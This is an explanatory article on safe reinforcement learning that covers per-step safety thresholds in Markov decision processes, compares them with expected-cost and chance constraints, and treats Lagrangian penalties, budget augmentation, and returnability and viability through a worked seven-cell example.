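# Safety functions and thresholds in reinforcement learning: the constraint g(s) ≥ h in a Markov decision process

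## What does it mean to put a safety function and a threshold in a Markov decision process?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This is dangerous when one wrong move can destroy the machine, as with a rover on a steep slope or a gas turbine under load. One way to deal with this is to specify a safety function g and a threshold h alongside the reward. The function gives each situation a number, with higher numbers meaning safer, and h is the lowest acceptable value. The agent must then collect its reward while keeping g at or above h at every step. In harder versions of the problem, it must do so without knowing g in advance.

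### The Markov decision process

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t from a set S and picks an action a_t from a set A. In general, a transition rule gives the probability P(s' | s, a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. In the deterministic case, the rule is a function f, so that s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Anything that affects safety, such as speed or remaining battery charge, therefore has to be part of the state.

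Each state carries a reward r(s). A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its value from a starting state s is the sum of the rewards it collects from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = r(s_0) + γ r(s_1) + γ² r(s_2) + …, where s_0 = s.

If transitions are random, the value is the average of this sum. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In an ordinary MDP, the agent's only goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

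### Adding the constraint

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the safety-constrained version as a tuple (S, A, f, r, g, γ). The sets S and A are finite, f is deterministic, r is positive and bounded, and g assigns a real number to every state. The problem is then to

maximise V^π(s_0) over policies π, subject to g(s_t) ≥ h for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

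The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, so it can accept a low reward now for a higher one later. The safety constraint g(s) ≥ h applies to each state separately, so visiting a very safe state doesn't make up for visiting an unsafe one. The agent doesn't try to maximize g, either. Wachi and Sui point out that the safest policy is often extremely conservative, such as staying put, which is why safety is a constraint and reward is the objective.

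The name "constrained MDP" can be misleading because much of the literature uses it for a limit on expected total cost, which is a weaker requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common formulations. The one above corresponds to the survey's instantaneous constraint with a fixed threshold, which must hold with probability one at each step. Algorithms that learn g from noisy measurements provide a slightly weaker guarantee, that the constraint holds at all steps with high probability. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) still uses the same tuple and problem.

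### A running example

Seven cells lie in a row, one unit apart. In each cell the agent can move left, move right or stay. A pit P is one unit below cell 3, and from cell 3 the agent can also move down into it. From P the agent can only stay or move to cell 6. The threshold is h = 0, and the agent starts in cell 2.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety g | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
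| Reward per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, an agent that ignores g gets the highest value, about 62.5, by stepping to cell 3, dropping into the pit, leaving it into cell 6 and staying in cell 7. Walking along the row takes one more move and yields 60.2. Both routes pass through cell 6, the only state below the threshold. The constraint rules out cell 6 and therefore also cell 7, which meets the threshold but can't be reached by a safe route. The agent's best remaining option is to walk to cell 5 and stay there, for a value of about 39.2. The constraint therefore lowers the value by 23.3, nearly all of it because of a cell where the agent would have spent only one step.

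The pit's safety value, g = 0.9, is further above the threshold than cell 5's, but the pit's only exit leads into cell 6.

### Where the formulation comes from

The idea of a safety function with a threshold goes back at least to Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, who worked at Siemens on the control of industrial plants. They defined safety through the reward itself. A transition is "fatal" if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state is "supercritical" if no policy starting from it can rule out a fatal transition. Their safety function estimates the lowest single reward that the agent would meet if it took a given action and then handed control to a backup policy, a cautious controller that leads the plant back to familiar, safe conditions. Where no such controller exists, they propose to learn one from a modified Bellman equation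 (the recursion that ordinarily defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows):

Q_min(s, a) = min over s' of min[ R(s, a, s'), max over a' of Q_min(s', a') ].

Here R(s, a, s') is the reward of the transition. This equation takes a minimum where the ordinary one adds, so the value of an action is the worst reward it can lead to if the agent then acts to keep that worst reward as high as possible.

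Hans and colleagues' test problem, a simplified gas turbine, shows why the current reward does not reliably indicate whether a state is safe. The state consists of a fuel level x and the strength y of a damaging "humming" in the combustion chamber. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, though the humming never falls below x/5, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. The reward is 4x² − ((y − x/5)/5)², evaluated after the step, and the threshold is −1. At x = 0.9 and y = 1 the reward is about 3.2, well above the threshold. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows because the fuel stays above 0.5 for too long. At the sixth cut the humming reaches 8.9 and the reward drops to about −1.7. Any other sequence of actions also ends in a fatal transition. In two experiments, Hans and colleagues explored large parts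 of the state space without a fatal transition, and the policies they derived from the data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166.

This early version uses one number for both reward and danger. That suits a plant where damage shows up in the reward, but not a rover whose scientific targets have nothing to do with the steepness of the ground. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) made safety a separate function. It left out reward and studied only how an agent can find out which states are safe. The paper kept the letter r for the safety function because that function takes the reward's usual place. Wachi and Sui then added the reward back alongside the safety function, which gives the tuple above.

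### Signs and scales

Many papers state the same constraint in cost form, where a cost c must stay at or below a limit τ and a higher cost means more danger. Setting c = −g and τ = −h turns one form into the other. The terms don't show which form a paper uses, so it is worth checking which direction is dangerous before comparing two results. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calls its function q a "safety function", although a state is unsafe when q is above its threshold. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) writes the constraint as h(x_t) ≤ 0, so h is the function and the threshold is zero.

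A bare change of sign is not always enough. The survey by Wachi and colleagues takes costs between 0 and 1, and its theorems on how the formulations relate depend on costs not being negative. If g ranges from g_min to g_max, a suitable cost is

c(s) = (g_max − g(s)) / (g_max − g_min), with limit τ = (g_max − h) / (g_max − g_min).

In the running example, this gives cell 2 a cost of 0, cell 5 a cost of 0.59 and cell 6 a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.86. The same states are safe as before.

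The constraint depends only on the margin g(s) − h. Adding a constant to both g and h changes nothing, so many authors set the threshold to zero, and multiplying both by a positive constant changes only the units. If g is known, applying any strictly increasing function to both sides also leaves the set of safe states unchanged. But if the agent has to learn g from measurements, a transformation that stretches some values and squeezes others does matter. It changes how fast g varies with distance and how noisy the readings are, and what a reading in one cell implies about the next depends on both.

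Margins also make it easy to combine requirements. Suppose a rover must stay off steep ground and must also keep enough charge in its battery, with safety functions g₁ and g₂ and thresholds h₁ and h₂. Both conditions hold exactly when

min( g₁(s) − h₁, g₂(s) − h₂ ) ≥ 0,

so a single safety function with threshold zero covers them, and the same goes for any number of conditions. (In cost form the minimum becomes a maximum of the amounts by which the limits are exceeded.) Since one margin is in metres and the other in watt-hours, the designer should divide each by a sensible scale first, or the combined number will say little about how close the rover is to trouble. The minimum also has a kink wherever the binding requirement switches, and statistical models that expect smooth functions fit kinks badly. Modelling each requirement separately and taking the minimum afterwards avoids that.

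### Safety that depends on the action

So far g has rated states, but the danger to a rover often depends on the action it takes. For example, a rover may be able to drive safely down a ledge that it cannot drive up. One could replace g(s) with g(s, a), but each algorithm would then need to be reworked. Turchetta and colleagues instead add an intermediate "action-state" s_a for every state s and action a. Taking action a in s leads first to s_a, whose only action leads to f(s, a), the state the agent would have reached anyway. The safety of the action is now the safety of a state, g(s_a), so a method built for state-dependent safety applies without modification.

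Adding a state for each state-action pair makes the MDP larger. With four moves per cell, a map of n cells becomes an MDP of about 5n states. Every move also takes two steps, so the discount would apply twice. Giving the action-states zero reward and using √γ for each step restores the original values. Turchetta and colleagues could skip this adjustment because they did not maximise reward. If only moves can be dangerous, the original states need a safety value at or above h so that they never violate the constraint.

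### Choosing g and h for a Mars rover

Turchetta and colleagues used the construction to encode a task for the Mars Science Laboratory, the NASA rover, on real terrain data. The rover can climb a slope of at most 30°, and on a steeper one it fails and may be damaged. The map consists of square cells with a side of 1 m, and H(s) is the height of the ground at cell s. For a move from s to a neighbouring cell s', the safety function is the height difference H(s) − H(s'), which is negative when the rover climbs. A 30° slope over 1 m is a rise of tan 30° = 0.577 m, so the physical limit would be h = −0.577 m. They set the threshold at a cautious 25° instead:

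H(s) − H(s') ≥ −tan 25° = −0.466 m.

A move that climbs 0.40 m is allowed, but one that climbs 0.50 m is not, even though the rover could manage it. Descents are always allowed, however steep, because the height difference is then positive. This modelling decision lets the rover drive into a crater it cannot leave.

On similar terrain, Wachi and Sui instead rated each cell by its own slope and declared cells steeper than 25° unsafe, whichever way the rover enters them. Murali and colleagues also rated cells by slope, using g(s) = −tan α, where α is the slope angle, with the threshold at 29°. This approach needs no action-states and keeps the rover off steep crater walls from above as well as from below, but it also forbids descents that a rover could safely make.

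Setting the threshold at 25° when the rover can climb 30° leaves a margin of 0.111 m of height per move. A move that breaks the constraint by less than that is still within what the rover can climb, so a small error in the terrain model does no damage. Turchetta and colleagues had some need of this margin, because they tuned the model's parameters for the map and used narrower confidence intervals than their theorem calls for. But the margin does not replace careful statistics. The researchers assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 m on each height, which gives a standard deviation of 0.106 m for the difference between two independent readings. An agent that relied on single pairs of readings would therefore accept a slope at the 30° limit about 15% of the time. With a threshold of 29°, the margin would be only 0.023 m.

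The reward lost to the margin depends on the terrain and can increase in jumps. The margin rules out every slope between 25° and 30°, and every place that can be reached only by crossing such slopes. In the running example, a designer could raise the threshold from 0 to 0.6 without changing which states are safe, so an agent that knows g would lose no reward. At 0.61, cell 5 is no longer safe, and the best safe value falls from 39.2 to 10, the value of collecting a reward of 1 forever. An agent that has to learn g starts losing reward at a lower threshold, since a higher threshold makes every state harder to prove safe.

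### When the only feedback is yes or no

All this assumes that the agent can measure g as a number. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, observe that in many applications the feedback says only whether an action in a given state is safe, particularly when it comes from human experts. Such a label fits the formulation (with g = 1 for safe, g = 0 for unsafe, and h = 1) and permits exactly the same policies, but it doesn't give the margin by which an action is safe or unsafe.

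In the running example, measuring g lets the agent identify safe cells before visiting them. Suppose it has measured g = 1.9 in cell 2 and knows that g changes by at most 0.9 per unit of distance, which is true of the values in the table. Then g is at least 1.0 in cell 3 and at least 0.1 in cell 4, so both are safe. With labels, the agent would learn only that cell 2 is safe. It could infer nothing about cell 3, because a label can change between adjacent cells, as it does between cells 5 and 6.

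Methods for binary feedback need another source for the missing information. Bennett and colleagues assume an offline oracle that the agent can query about the safety of state-action pairs. Their algorithm, SABRE, identifies regions where safety is still uncertain and controls the number of queries. Under their technical assumptions, it never takes an unsafe action during training. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) models the label with a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of known features determines the probability that the label is "safe". This sum in effect gives the binary label an underlying numerical value.

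## How does a threshold at every step differ from a limit on average or total cost?

An agent can meet a limit on average or total cost while regularly entering unsafe states. In the running example, walking along the row from cell 2 to cell 7 gives safety values of 1.9, 1.6, 1.2, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.93, well above the threshold of 0, so the walk satisfies a limit on the average, but it violates the per-step constraint because the value at cell 6 is below 0.

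### Seven formulations

The seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues all maximise expected reward and differ only in the safety constraint. In the table, an episode is one run from the starting state, with steps t = 0, …, T, and the sums run over all steps. Step t has a cost c_t ≥ 0, and γ_c discounts later costs. The limit is τ for the cost of a single step and d for a total. U is the set of unsafe states, and E and P are the average and the probability over the episodes that a policy produces.

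| No. | Quantity with a limit | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected total cost | E[ Σ γ_c^t c_t ] ≤ d |
| 2 | Expected visits to unsafe states | E[ Σ γ_c^t 1(s_t ∈ U) ] ≤ d |
| 3 | Probability of any unsafe visit | P( s_t ∈ U for some t ) ≤ δ |
| 4 | Expected cost of each step | E[ c_t ] ≤ τ_t for every t |
| 5 | Total cost of every episode | P( Σ γ_c^t c_t ≤ d ) = 1 |
| 6 | Cost of each step | P( c_t ≤ τ ) = 1 for every t |
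| 7 | Cost of each step, changing limit | P( c_t ≤ τ_t ) = 1 for every t |

Numbers 1 to 4 bound an expectation, including number 3, because a probability is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Numbers 5 to 7 must hold with probability one, or "almost surely". The constraint g(s) ≥ h is number 6. Number 7 lets the limit change over time, as when a car enters a zone with a lower speed limit. Other formulations limit, for example, the variance of the return or the conditional value at risk (the average over the worst few per cent of episodes).

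Number 4 constrains the average safety over episodes at each step. Suppose that from cell 3 the agent moves down into the pit with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and then takes the shortest path to cell 7. At step 3 it is in cell 6 with probability 2/3 and in cell 5 with probability 1/3, so its expected safety is 2/3 × (−0.3) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0. Its expected safety is higher at all other steps, so the policy satisfies number 4 with a threshold of 0, even though every episode passes through cell 6.

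*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) objects to expectation-based limits in general because they don't control how violations are distributed. An earlier method, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), limits the largest violation in an episode, and therefore the violation at every step. But it limits this maximum only in expectation, so good episodes can still offset a bad one.

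### Why Lagrangian penalties fit totals

The standard method for an expected total is to subtract a penalty from the reward. With a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, the agent maximises

V_r(π) − λ ( V_c(π) − d ),

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost. If both use the same discount, V_r − λV_c is simply the value of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can find the best policy for a given λ. An outer loop raises λ while the expected cost exceeds d and lowers it otherwise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) supports this approach with a theorem. The penalised problem with the best λ has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). In practice λ tends to oscillate during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement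 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the updates as a feedback loop and damps them with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances.

The running example shows why this doesn't enforce a limit at each step. In cost form, the limit is 0.86 per step, which adds up to 8.64 over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, so 8.64 is the natural limit on the total. The route through the pit and cell 6 to cell 7 has a total cost of only 5.10, so the limit isn't binding, the best λ is 0, and the agent ignores safety.

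Tightening the limit doesn't help. For any λ below about 10.3, the agent still takes the route through cell 6. Above 10.3, it stays in cell 2 forever, for a value of 10. The agent doesn't choose cell 5, the best safe option, at any λ, because staying there has a total cost of 4.69, almost as high as the unsafe route's, and a much lower value. If the limit is 2.55, the best policy is to toss a coin at the start and either stay in cell 2 or go through cell 6. Half of all episodes then violate the threshold, and the average value is 36.2, less than the 39.2 available safely in cell 5.

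A known limitation is that no fixed weighting of reward and cost produces the desired policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this for expected totals by adding the multipliers to the state, so the policy can change with them.

A better cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. This is number 2, and with d = 0 it permits the same policies as a threshold at every step. In the example, cell 6 is worth 82 to the agent and cell 5 is worth 50, so any penalty above 32 keeps it out of cell 6. But the penalty needed depends on the rewards and the discount, and at γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 392. A learning agent starts without this number, and if it finds it by raising λ after each violation, it has to commit violations along the way. Slater's condition also fails, since no policy can have fewer than zero unsafe visits.

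One could instead use a separate multiplier for each state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe SSAC, an algorithm in which a neural network outputs the multiplier λ(s). According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the ideal multiplier is zero where the state is safe, finite on the boundary, and infinite where no safe option exists. A network cannot output infinity, so the method treats any multiplier above a chosen level as infinite. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges that the multiplier should depend on state and action, but uses a single number because that number grew large enough in its experiments to enforce the constraints. Zhao and colleagues classify such penalty methods as safe "after convergence" at best, since policies may violate the constraint before then.

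### From a total budget to a limit at every step

An almost-sure limit on the total cost (number 5) can be rewritten exactly as a limit on each step. Let η_t be the budget that remains before step t:

η_0 = d, η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ_c.

The division by γ_c converts the remainder into the units of the next step, whose cost counts for less. Working backwards through the recursion gives

η_t = γ_c^(−t) ( d − Σ_{k<t} γ_c^k c_k ).

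The condition c_t ≤ η_t is therefore the same as Σ_{k≤t} γ_c^k c_k ≤ d, which means that the running total is still within the budget after step t. Since costs are never negative, the running total never falls. If it is within the budget at the end, it was within the budget all along. Hence

Σ_{k=0}^{T} γ_c^k c_k ≤ d exactly when c_t ≤ η_t for every t = 0, …, T.

With γ_c = 1, a budget of 1.0 and costs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the budgets remaining before each step are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The first two steps pass. The third fails because its cost of 0.3 exceeds the remaining 0.1, which agrees with the total cost of 1.2 exceeding the original budget of 1.0. With γ_c = 0.8, the remaining budgets are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.3125, so all three steps pass. Discounting gives less weight to later harm, which safety engineers rarely want.

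Lemma 1 in the survey by Wachi and colleagues states this equivalence with a small error. Its sum ends at the step before the current one, so the limit doesn't cover the last cost. In the example with γ_c = 1, the first two costs add up to 0.9, which satisfies the printed condition even though the third step takes the total over the budget. The survey's proof uses the full sum.

The result also depends on costs not being negative. Suppose a car with 10 litres in its tank needs 12 litres to reach a station where it can take on 5. Its net consumption is 7 litres, within the 10-litre budget, but it runs out of fuel before reaching the station. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) handles such cases by requiring the running total to stay within the budget at every step.

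### Are the per-step formulations the general case?

Wachi and colleagues conclude that formulations 4 and 7 are the general ones, with 4 covering 1 and 2, and 7 covering 5 and 6. They define one problem as transformable into another if the second can be set up to permit exactly the same policies.

If the limits τ_t are fixed numbers, this claim is false. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total budget of 1, and the agent chooses a cost of 0.2 or 0.8 at each step. The budget permits 0.8 at either step but not at both. Fixed limits that permit 0.8 at either step also permit it at both, because each limit applies regardless of what happens at the other step. Redefining the cost of a step does not change this. The example has no randomness, so it refutes both the expected and the almost-sure versions of the claim.

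The claim for number 7 holds if the limit may depend on what has happened so far. In the example, the limit at the second step would be 0.2 after a high-cost first step and 0.8 after a low-cost one. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) introduced number 7 in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They allow the limit to depend on earlier steps by assuming that the agent learns the limit for step t only when it reaches that step.

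The expected version is more awkward because the limit at step t becomes E[η_t], the average remaining budget under the current policy. If the agent changes its behaviour at step 0, the limit at step 5 changes too, and the agent can't determine that limit from what it observes during an episode. The equation is correct, but it doesn't provide a threshold for checking individual steps. The 2023 paper places expected total costs outside its scope. It does include the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an expected total with costs of 0 and 1, but only by letting both the cost and the limit depend on the policy.

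### Adding the budget to the state

A history-dependent limit requires the agent to remember its accumulated cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily bad, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can choose a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, or no reward at no cost. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward half the time and receives 5 on average. An agent without memory must always decline the reward, since taking it would exceed the budget in half of all episodes.

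*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget z_t to the state. This budget starts at d and follows the same recursion as η_t. The constraint becomes z_t ≥ 0 at every step, which has the form g ≥ h, with z as the safety function g and 0 as the threshold h. A limit on total cost that must hold almost surely is thus a case of number 6 in a larger MDP.

Sootla and colleagues then replace the constraint with a penalty. The agent minimises its ordinary task cost while z ≥ 0 and incurs a large cost n at every step once z is negative. They prove that as n grows, the optimal value converges to the optimal value under an infinite penalty. They also show that any optimal policy with a finite cost under the infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability one and is optimal among all policies that do so. The method changes only the environment, so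 it works with existing algorithms.

They tested it with three standard deep learning algorithms on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. All the trajectories they evaluated after training stayed within the budget. Lagrangian methods and CPO, a well-known algorithm for limiting expected total cost, both produced trajectories that exceeded it. On a double pendulum with deterministic dynamics, those methods met the limit on average, but trajectories from some starting positions exceeded it. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state in the double pendulum task, the agent left part of its budget unused and performed worse.

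"Almost surely" describes the ideal problem, which the trained networks only approximate. Even if none of the 500 test trajectories (100 from each of five training runs) exceeded the budget, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few trajectories exceeded it. The penalty also needs tuning. Raising n to 100 reduced outliers, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons. The method doesn't prevent violations during training.

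Adding the accumulated cost to the state also works for weaker constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this method for limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and on conditional value at risk.

The larger state makes the problem harder. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under an almost-sure budget is NP-hard because the knapsack problem is a special case, in which each action is an item with a value and a weight, and the budget is the capacity of the sack. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. They address this by using costs with few digits, which keeps the number of possible totals small, or by allowing a slight overrun. A threshold on each state avoids this difficulty if g and the transitions are known, because the designer can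 remove the forbidden states, along with any from which the agent cannot avoid them, and solve an ordinary MDP.

### Three meanings of "safe with high probability"

When transitions are random or the agent is still learning g, authors often promise safety with probability 1 − δ. This can mean that

- each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ,
- a whole episode is free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ, or
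- the whole learning run, over all its episodes, is free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ.

If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each episode has a 1% chance of failure, a run of 1,000 independent episodes is almost certain to contain at least one failure.

The promise for a whole episode is the joint chance constraint, number 3 in the table. It is hard to optimise directly. As *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) explains, it is generally nonconvex and intractable, so most methods replace it with a simpler bound based on Boole's inequality:

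P( some step is unsafe ) ≤ Σ P( step t is unsafe ) = E[ number of unsafe steps ].

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ therefore guarantees the joint constraint, without assuming that failures are independent. For 100 steps and δ = 1%, the average failure probability per step can be at most 0.01%. The converse doesn't hold. Suppose the agent gets stuck in an unsafe region for 50 steps in 1% of episodes and stays safe in the rest. The policy meets the joint constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

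*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the reward lost through this substitution. For an episode with steps 0 to T, the loss is at most λ̂ δ T/(T+1), where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier of the stricter problem. At δ = 0 the two problems coincide. The bound is useful only if λ̂ is small, and λ̂ is large when the constraint is hard to meet. The paper also gives a formula for the gradient of the joint probability, so an agent can optimise that probability without the substitution.

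To guarantee safety for a whole run, algorithms that learn g, such as those of Turchetta and colleagues and of Wachi and Sui, rely on confidence intervals that contain the true g at all states and times with probability 1 − δ. If the intervals are right, no step is unsafe, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ, however long the run. In MASE, from the 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues, the probability 1 − δ covers all states and actions for only one set of intervals. Since the agent updates the intervals after each episode, a guarantee for the whole run requires all the updated sets to be valid together.

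Some guarantees combine two probabilities. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider K successive policy updates. If the first policy satisfies its constraint, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ every later policy does too, up to a small error. But if the constraint allows a 1% chance of failure per episode, about one episode in a hundred may still fail throughout training. For 100 updates with 99% overall confidence and an estimation error of 0.01, their formula requires more than 200,000 episodes per update. That is feasible only in simulation, where they trained their policies before transferring them to a humanoid robot and a drone.

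### Which formulation to use

Wachi and colleagues note that requiring a constraint to hold with probability one usually gives more safety and less reward. The running example quantifies this tradeoff, again with γ = 0.9.

| Constraint | Best value | Episodes through cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 8.64 | 62.5 | all |
| At most one unsafe step in any episode | 62.5 | all |
| Expected safety of at least 0 at each step | 61.7 | all |
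| At most 10% of episodes contain an unsafe step | 41.5 | 10% |
| g(s) ≥ 0 at every step | 39.2 | none |

Each percentage point of permitted failure adds about 0.23 to the value here. Giving up 23.3 to avoid cell 6 is a waste if passing through it only wears the tyres slightly. But if cell 6 destroys the rover, the value of 62.5 is unattainable because the rover never reaches cell 7 to collect the reward.

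A limit on expected total cost suits harm that accumulates slowly and averages out over many episodes, such as wear or energy use across a fleet. It also has mature software support. According to the survey, the widely used open-source libraries mostly implement formulations 1 and 5. An almost-sure limit on total cost suits a supply that can run out during a single episode, such as fuel. A threshold at every step suits tasks where one bad step can do irreversible damage, and a time-varying threshold suits tasks where the danger itself changes, as with moving obstacles.

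A threshold that must hold with probability one can be met only if a safe action always exists. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that this guarantee is impossible when random costs have no upper bound. For example, if gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can ensure that a drone never touches a wall. The designer then has to accept a small failure probability per episode or per run, or limit the sum of all violations without letting safe steps cancel them.

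One machine may need several kinds of constraint at once. A Mars rover, for example, needs a threshold on the steepness of the ground at every step and a limit on expected total wheel wear. Its battery charge is a budget, but if the state includes the remaining charge, a threshold on that charge enforces the same limit.

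## When is a state above the threshold still unsafe to enter?

An agent that knows g and the transitions can list every state that meets the threshold, but some of those states are still unsafe to enter. In the running example, cell 7 and the pit P both meet the threshold, but the agent can't reach cell 7 safely, and if it enters P, it can't safely leave.

### Reaching a state and getting back

Turchetta and colleagues express these two conditions as operators, which turn one set of states into another. The reach operator adds to a set S every state that the agent can enter from S in one step:

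R^reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = f(s', a) for some s' in S and some action a }.

The return operator works backwards from a target set S̄. It adds those states of S from which a single action leads into S̄:

R^ret(S, S̄) = S̄ ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in S̄ for some action a }.

The way back may take several steps, so the n-step version applies the operator n times:

R_n^ret(S, S̄) = R^ret(S, R_{n−1}^ret(S, S̄)), starting from R_1^ret = R^ret.

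This set contains every state from which the agent can reach S̄ in at most n steps while passing only through S. As n grows, the set stops changing, and it then contains every state from which the agent can reach S̄ this way, however many steps it takes.

In the running example, let S be the seven states that meet the threshold and let the safe seed S₀ be cell 2. The agent can return to cell 2 in one step from cells 1 and 3, in two steps from cell 4, and in three steps from cell 5. Cell 6 isn't in S, and the agent can't return from cell 7 or P without passing through it. Allowing more steps therefore adds no states, and the limit is cells 1 to 5.

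The agent may enter a state if the state meets the threshold, is one step away from a state already admitted, and has a safe way back. Starting from cell 2, the admitted set grows to cells 1 to 3, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 5, and stops there. At the second expansion the reach operator offers both cell 4 and P, and the return condition rejects P. (SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues built on these operators, replaces the threshold check with a statistical one because it has to learn g.)

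The agent doesn't have to return the way it came. If the pit's exit led to cell 5, the agent could return from P through cells 5, 4 and 3. P would then be admitted, even though the agent still couldn't climb directly from P to cell 3.

The admitted set also depends on the seed. A rover that lands in the pit can use P alone as its seed, since it can stay there, but its admitted set never grows. For larger seeds, Turchetta and colleagues require that the agent can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. This requirement and the return condition together ensure that the agent can travel safely between any two admitted states.

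### Ergodicity

The return condition comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a helicopter that has crashed, or for a skier in a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only policies that preserve the ability to return with a chosen probability. A policy is safe at level 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random time can get back to its home state with probability at least 0.9.

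This requirement involves no safety function and would not, on its own, protect the agent in the running example. If the agent may pass through cell 6, it can reach each of the eight states from any other, so the MDP is ergodic and every policy counts as safe. The requirement excludes P and cell 7 only if entering cell 6 wrecks the rover in the model. Turchetta and colleagues instead require ergodicity within the set of states that meet the threshold.

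Moldovan and Abbeel also allow random and uncertain transitions, which they show make safety harder to define. Suppose the agent knows that one of two exits leads home, but not which one. A way back exists in either case, but entering is unsafe if a wrong guess can't be undone. They therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities. A list of permitted states isn't enough to define safety either. The risk can depend on how often the agent visits a state, so a safe policy and an unsafe one may use the same state and action.

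Deciding whether a safe policy exists in this setting is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that uses the average transition probabilities and deducts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. The agent first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the lower bound on its chance of return high enough, and repeats both computations after each step. Turchetta and colleagues object that this means solving a large linear program every time. They avoid this by assuming known, deterministic transitions, for which a set of permitted states is enough.

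### Viability and returnability

A state is viable if the agent can satisfy the constraint forever from there, whether or not it can go back. To find the viable states, one starts with all states that meet the threshold, removes any state from which every action leads out of the set, and repeats until nothing changes. In the running example this removes nothing, because the agent can stay wherever it is. P and cell 7 are therefore viable, though they are not returnable. If the agent can stay within the seed forever, every returnable state is also viable, because the agent can go back to the seed and remain there.

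A learner that must keep exploring has good reason to require returnability. If it falls into the pit early on, it collects a reward of 1 per step from then on and never discovers the reward of 5 in cell 5. In Turchetta and colleagues' Mars rover example, the safety function alone would allow the rover to drive into a crater that it can't leave. The returnability condition prevents this.

Requiring returnability can be needlessly strict when the task is fixed and the environment is known. If the pit gave a reward of 8 per step, an agent that entered and stayed would obtain a value of 66.7 without ever violating the threshold, whereas an agent that had to be able to return could obtain at most 39.2, in cell 5. A probe on the last leg of its mission would be right to accept the one-way trip.

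### The safety value

Control engineers usually determine viability by computing a number for each state. The safety value V(s) is the largest worst-case margin that the agent can secure from s onwards, and it satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s) − h, max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

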